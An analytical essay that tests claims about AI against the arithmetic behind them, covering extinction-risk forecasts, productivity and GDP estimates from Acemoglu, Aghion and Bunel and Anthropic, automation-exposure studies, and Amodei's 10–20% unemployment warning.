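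Narayanan and Kapoor think track records can't help with rare events. They imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a probability below 1%. They calculate that being 95% sure of telling the two apart would take about a hundred million forecasts with a logarithmic score and about a trillion with the Brier score.

These numbers are far too high for a real tournament. Narayanan and Kapoor assume that the two people forecast different events, so that luck affects their scores separately. If they answer the same questions, most of the luck cancels out. With the Brier score and probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 1, as in their example, the number needed is

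3 × (1.645 ÷ 0.01)² ≈ 81,000 questions

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations that gives 95% confidence. The logarithmic score needs about 110,000. Only one question in a hundred concerns an event with a probability below 1%, and the other 99 are no use for telling the two apart. A contest made up entirely of such rare events would need only about 800 questions with the Brier score.

Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong that exaggerated tail risks can't be detected in principle, but they are largely right in practice. The persuasion tournament had only 38 resolved questions, and a forecaster who learned to judge rare floods or bank failures might still be very bad at judging AI.

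They also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who worry about AI are more likely to study it or make forecasts about it. They also argue that an unsure forecaster will report the high end of their range, because the logarithmic score penalizes anyone who gives 0% to something that happens. This second argument is weaker because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, the score rewards reporting the mean of the range, not its high end.

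Doom Debates' *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses Narayanan and Kapoor's essay of misunderstanding Bayesian reasoning, in which a probability expresses a degree of belief and doesn't have to be based on past cases. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object in principle to probabilities for unique events, but they argue that these particular estimates lack a justification that a government could give to the citizens its policies would burden. In *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus answers that forecasts make people accountable, since anyone can check who has been right about AI progress. Narayanan and Kapoor would accept this for forecasts of AI's abilities, which can be checked within a few years, but not for forecasts of extinction.

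The best reply came from a reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay, who wrote that uncertainty weakens the arguments on both sides. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they can't be confident of that if nobody can estimate the risk. They put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict people's freedom, which is a defensible political principle but doesn't show that the risk is low. They also recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible, and the same reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to work if the risk is high.

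With a world population of 8.2 billion, a 1% chance of extinction amounts to 82 million expected deaths, and a 0.01% chance to 820,000. The dispute over the probability matters because a government that relied on expected damage would have reason to act in either case, but would accept much higher costs in the first. Since even the lower probability would justify action, Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite reward makes any probability, however small, decisive.

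Another reader objected that judging a policy requires an estimate of how much it would change the risk, which a single probability of doom doesn't provide, however accurate it is. It's also unclear what "no safety measures" would mean, since companies would work on controlling their systems even if they only wanted to sell them.

The survey of biosecurity experts comes closer to what a government needs, because the experts estimated the risk in the same scenario with and without safeguards. Their median estimate of the annual risk of an epidemic that kills at least 100,000 people was 1.25% without safeguards and 0.4% with them. These estimates imply that safeguards would save at least 850 expected lives a year if the scenario came about.

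(0.0125 − 0.004) × 100,000 = 850

If the experts have exaggerated the benefit tenfold, the minimum is 85 lives a year. A government can compare either number with the cost of screening DNA orders without first settling the probability of extinction.

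## How well do the checks work on claims about growth and jobs?

Economists also multiply factors to estimate how much AI will add to the economy, and their answers can differ tenfold even when they use the same formula. The best-known low estimate is from Daron Acemoglu's *The simple macroeconomics of AI* (2025, first released in 2024). He estimated that AI would raise *total factor productivity* (TFP), the output an economy gets from given amounts of labor and capital, by about 0.66% over ten years.

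### One formula, several answers

The formula relies on Hulten's theorem. If an activity that makes up 5% of the economy becomes 10% cheaper, the whole economy becomes about 0.5% more productive, because people can use the labor and equipment they save for something else. The theorem is exact only for small changes. Using it requires two estimates, the share of the economy affected and the average saving.

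Acemoglu split each of these in two. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) keeps his four factors but uses its own ranges for the first three.

| Factor | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel, low | Baseline | High |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of output from tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | 18.5% | 60% | 68% |
| Share of those tasks where using AI pays | 23% | 23% | 50% | 80% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 27% | 40% | 40% |
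| Labor's share of the cost | 57% | 57% | 57% | 57% |
| Extra TFP growth per year, percentage points | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.68 | 1.24 |

Multiplying Acemoglu's column gives 0.70%, close to his published total.

0.199 × 0.23 × 0.27 × 0.57 ≈ 0.0070

Aghion and Bunel's baseline is nearly ten times as high. The exposed share accounts for a factor of 3, the profitable share for 2.2 and the cost saving for 1.5.

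Aghion and Bunel's 60% for exposure is probably too high. It is the share of workers in highly exposed occupations, from a study that rated occupations by the abilities they require, and those workers also do many tasks that AI can't help with. Acemoglu's 23% for the share of exposed tasks worth automating is probably too low, since it comes from a study of computer vision and is based on AI getting no cheaper for ten years. Aghion and Bunel's 50% for the same share is based on computing costs falling 22% a year. Using the lower exposure figure and the baseline values for the rest gives about 0.23 points of productivity growth a year, three times Acemoglu's estimate and a third of Aghion and Bunel's.

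0.199 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.57 ≈ 0.023 over ten years

The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?*, which adds adoption rates and the links between industries, gets 0.25 to 0.6 points.

In November 2025 Anthropic had Claude estimate, for 100,000 of its customers' conversations, how long each task would have taken a professional without AI and how long it took with AI. The estimated time saving averaged about 80%. Anthropic calculated that universal use of current models would add 1.8 percentage points a year to the growth of *labor productivity*, or output per hour of work, for ten years. That is equivalent to about 1.1 percentage points a year of TFP growth, or 16 times Acemoglu's estimate.

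The difference comes mostly from the savings. Anthropic counts a saving as the natural logarithm of the speedup. An 80% saving makes a task five times as fast, so it counts as 1.61. The 1.8 points a year therefore imply that the tasks make up about 11% of paid work.

(10 × 0.018) ÷ ln 5 ≈ 0.11

Anthropic's estimate covers 11% of work, which is 2.4 times Acemoglu's share of 4.6% (19.9% × 23%), but its gain per task is six times his 0.27. Randomized trials have found smaller savings, and Anthropic lists results of 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and, in one case, less than zero. Claude also couldn't see how long people spent checking and fixing its work afterward. If the saving on that 11% of work were 27%, the gain would be about 0.35 percentage points a year instead of 1.8.

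0.11 × ln(1 ÷ 0.73) ≈ 0.035 over ten years

Using the logarithm also assumes that people spend as many hours on the faster task as before and so do five times as much of it. A teacher who can plan a lesson in a fifth of the time doesn't need five times as many lesson plans. In January 2026 Anthropic allowed for such bottlenecks, which cut the estimate to 0.7–0.9 points, or to 0.6–0.8 after also allowing for tasks that Claude fails.

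A more worrying footnote in the same report describes how Anthropic handled rare tasks in a new sample of a million conversations. Including every task with at least 15 conversations would have raised the estimate to about 5 points a year. Anthropic instead required 200 because that cutoff reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8, so the second sample doesn't confirm the first. The choice of cutoff also changes the result more than either correction does.

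Goldman Sachs's 2023 estimate of 7% is a gain in world GDP, while Acemoglu's 0.66%, which is often compared with it, is a gain in total factor productivity (TFP). Higher productivity also attracts investment, so GDP rises by more than TFP. Dividing the TFP gain by labor's share of income gives a rough estimate of the GDP gain.

0.66% ÷ 0.57 ≈ 1.2%

The gap is then about sixfold instead of tenfold. Goldman's ten-year period also starts only once AI is in wide use. For the United States alone, the same report estimated almost 1.5 percentage points a year of extra labor productivity growth, which adds up to about 16% over ten years, so it could have supported a headline figure more than twice as large.

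### What the formula leaves out

A limit test shows the largest gain this formula can produce. If AI could do every task, was always profitable to use, and cut labor costs to zero, the first three factors would all be 100% and the gain would be 57% over ten years.

1.57^(1/10) ≈ 1.046, or 4.6% a year

Anthropic's Dario Amodei has described a possible future in which the economy grows 10% a year, which would make it 2.6 times as large after ten years. Nobody can use Acemoglu's formula to argue against this scenario, because the formula measures a single round of savings on the tasks people do today and can't produce that much growth with any inputs.

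Acemoglu's estimate leaves out new tasks and faster research. Aghion and Bunel stress that cheaper production raises output once, while faster research could raise the growth rate permanently. If research raises TFP by 0.8% a year and AI makes research 1.5 times as productive, AI would add 0.4 percentage points to annual TFP growth, six times the gain Acemoglu estimates. This may be too high, since millions of AI-suggested materials are of little use until someone tests them in a laboratory.

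Aghion and Bunel also compared AI with earlier technologies. Labor productivity growth rose by 1.3 points a year in Europe's electricity boom of the 1920s and by 0.8 points in the American computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. Acemoglu's estimate for AI, converted to labor productivity, is about 0.12 points, roughly a seventh of the gain from computers. This is limited evidence that his estimate is too low, because the comparison includes only two technologies, both known for their success, and electricity took about thirty years to raise productivity.

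### What AI has added so far

Building data centers adds to GDP before anyone uses them, but it is easy to mistake the spending for growth. Van Nieuwerburgh (2026), in *Financing the AI Buildout*, expects capital spending by five large technology companies to exceed $800 billion in 2026, or about 2.7% of a $30 trillion economy. But Harvard economist Jason Furman (2026), in *The AI Boom's Two Engines*, estimates that the buildout has raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, based on running the Federal Reserve's model of the economy with and without it.

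Most of the gap comes from imports. If a company spends $10 billion on a data center and $7 billion of that goes to foreign chips, investment rises by $10 billion, but the national accounts subtract the $7 billion, so GDP rises by $3 billion. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) likewise found that AI spending in 2025 boosted demand much more than GDP. Some of the spending also takes place outside the United States, and higher interest rates discourage other investment, such as housing.

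An earlier calculation by Furman gave a very different number. The Fortune article *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1% in the first half* (Lichtenberg, 2025) reported his finding that the US economy would barely have grown in early 2025 without investment in information technology. He removed the investment but not the imports that came with it, so the calculation can't show how the economy would have done without the boom.

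The rise in technology stocks also leads people to spend more, which adds about as much to GDP as the construction. Furman puts the two together at 0.6% of GDP. Analysts quoted by Fortune (2026) credited the same two sources with a third of growth in late 2025. If growth were 2% a year, a third would be about 0.7 points in one year, slightly more than Furman's total for the whole boom. The choice of model could explain a difference that small.

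Evidence that AI is making workers more productive is much weaker. According to *AI真的提高了生产力了吗？* (冯, 2026), Furman said in July that AI may have added about 0.5 points to labor productivity since 2019. Acemoglu's estimate converts to about 1.2 points over ten years. If Furman is right, AI has already produced about 40% of that gain, mostly since 2023. That suggests Acemoglu's estimate was too low, but Furman's figure is an informed guess. Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026) write in a Federal Reserve staff paper, *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, that the recent pickup in productivity probably has causes that predate generative AI.

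### Why exposed jobs are not lost jobs

In 2013 Carl Frey and Michael Osborne, of Oxford University, estimated that 47% of US jobs were at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. With help from other researchers, they labeled 70 occupations as automatable or not, then trained a statistical model on those labels to give each of 702 occupations a probability of automation. The 47% is the share of workers in occupations with a probability above 70%.

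The Oxford study gave everyone in an occupation the same score. In 2016 Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn instead used a survey in which individual workers described what they did. Bookkeeping clerks had a 98% probability of automation in the Oxford study, but only about a quarter of them worked without teamwork or face-to-face contact. Using the same 70% threshold, they found that 9% of US jobs were at high risk, rather than 47%. With 163.6 million Americans now employed, the two estimates correspond to 15 million and 77 million jobs.

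Both are estimates of what machines could do, and Frey and Osborne wrote that they weren't trying to predict how many jobs would disappear. US employment has grown by about 20 million since 2013, which is evidence against the 47% as a forecast, but not against the study.

Whether an exposed job disappears depends partly on which tasks AI takes over. Anthropic's January report found that people had used Claude for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of occupations. Claude covers only two of data entry workers' nine tasks, but one of them takes up most of their day. It covers half of microbiologists' tasks, but not the laboratory work that takes the most time.

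Employment also depends on how much more customers buy. The number of workers needed is the output customers want divided by the output per worker. When AI makes each worker 25% more productive, employment falls by 20% if demand stays the same and doesn't fall if demand also rises by 25%. In May 2026 Amodei described a hopeful case in which AI automates 90% of a job and everyone becomes ten times as productive at the remaining 10%. Employment in that job would then stay the same only if customers wanted ten times as much. That may be true of software, but it is hard to imagine for tax returns.

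### Ten to twenty percent unemployment

Amodei's best-known warning is more specific. In Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (May 2025), he said that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to 10–20% within one to five years, or between May 2026 and May 2030. US unemployment was 4.0% in November 2026, or 6.87 million people in a labor force of 170.5 million, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2026).

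10%: 17.05 million − 6.87 million ≈ 10.2 million more unemployed

20%: 34.1 million − 6.87 million ≈ 27.2 million more unemployed

For the unemployment rate to reach 10% by 2030, 42 months away, the number of unemployed people would have to rise by about 240,000 a month. Reaching 20% would take a rise of about 650,000 a month. Over the past year, the number fell by about 76,000 a month. Unemployment has risen faster than 240,000 a month before. Between December 2007 and October 2009, the number of unemployed Americans rose from about 7.7 million to 15.4 million, or 350,000 a month. Reaching 10% by 2030 would take a slower rise that lasted nearly twice as long.

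The two parts of the warning can also be checked against each other. Suppose half of employed Americans do white-collar work and a fifth of those, about 16 million people, have entry-level jobs. If half of those 16 million lost their jobs and none found other work, unemployment would be about 8.8%.

(6.87 + 8.2) ÷ 170.5 ≈ 8.8%

By these guesses, 10% is within reach, but 20% would require more job losses than there are entry-level white-collar jobs.

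The 4.0% unemployment rate makes the labor market look better than it is. Rainey (2026) points out in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* that the labor force has shrunk by a million in a year, and people who stop looking for work don't count as unemployed. If the same share of adults had been in the labor force as a year earlier, the labor force would have had 1.76 million more people. Counting all of them as unemployed gives an upper bound on how much the headline rate understates unemployment.

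(6.87 + 1.76) ÷ (170.5 + 1.76) ≈ 5.0%

That is half a point worse than a year earlier, instead of half a point better, but only half of Amodei's lower figure. Many of the missing people have probably retired. The AI boom is also lowering unemployment for now, by about 0.3 points in Furman's estimate, and that effect would disappear if the boom ended.

So the November figures refute only the earliest version of the warning, in which unemployment reaches 10% after about a year. They can't refute the claim that unemployment could reach that level later, or rule out a sudden rise in 2028. *Anthropic’s head of economics just explained why we haven’t seen a white-collar bloodbath* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Peter McCrory, Amodei's own head of economics, found no relative worsening of unemployment among workers whose tasks Claude is often used to automate, and doesn't expect AI to raise unemployment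 noticeably by mid-2027.

McCrory's comparison is a better test of AI's effect than the national rate, since a recession or a boom would affect both groups of workers. But the official statistics classify unemployed people by their last job, so the comparison probably misses graduates who have never had one. McCrory does report weaker hiring of young people in exposed occupations, which is where Amodei expected the damage to start.

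The longer unemployment stays at 4%, the faster it would have to rise to reach 10% by May 2030. If it is still 4% in November 2028, the number of unemployed people would have to grow by about 570,000 a month, much faster than in the 2007–2009 recession.
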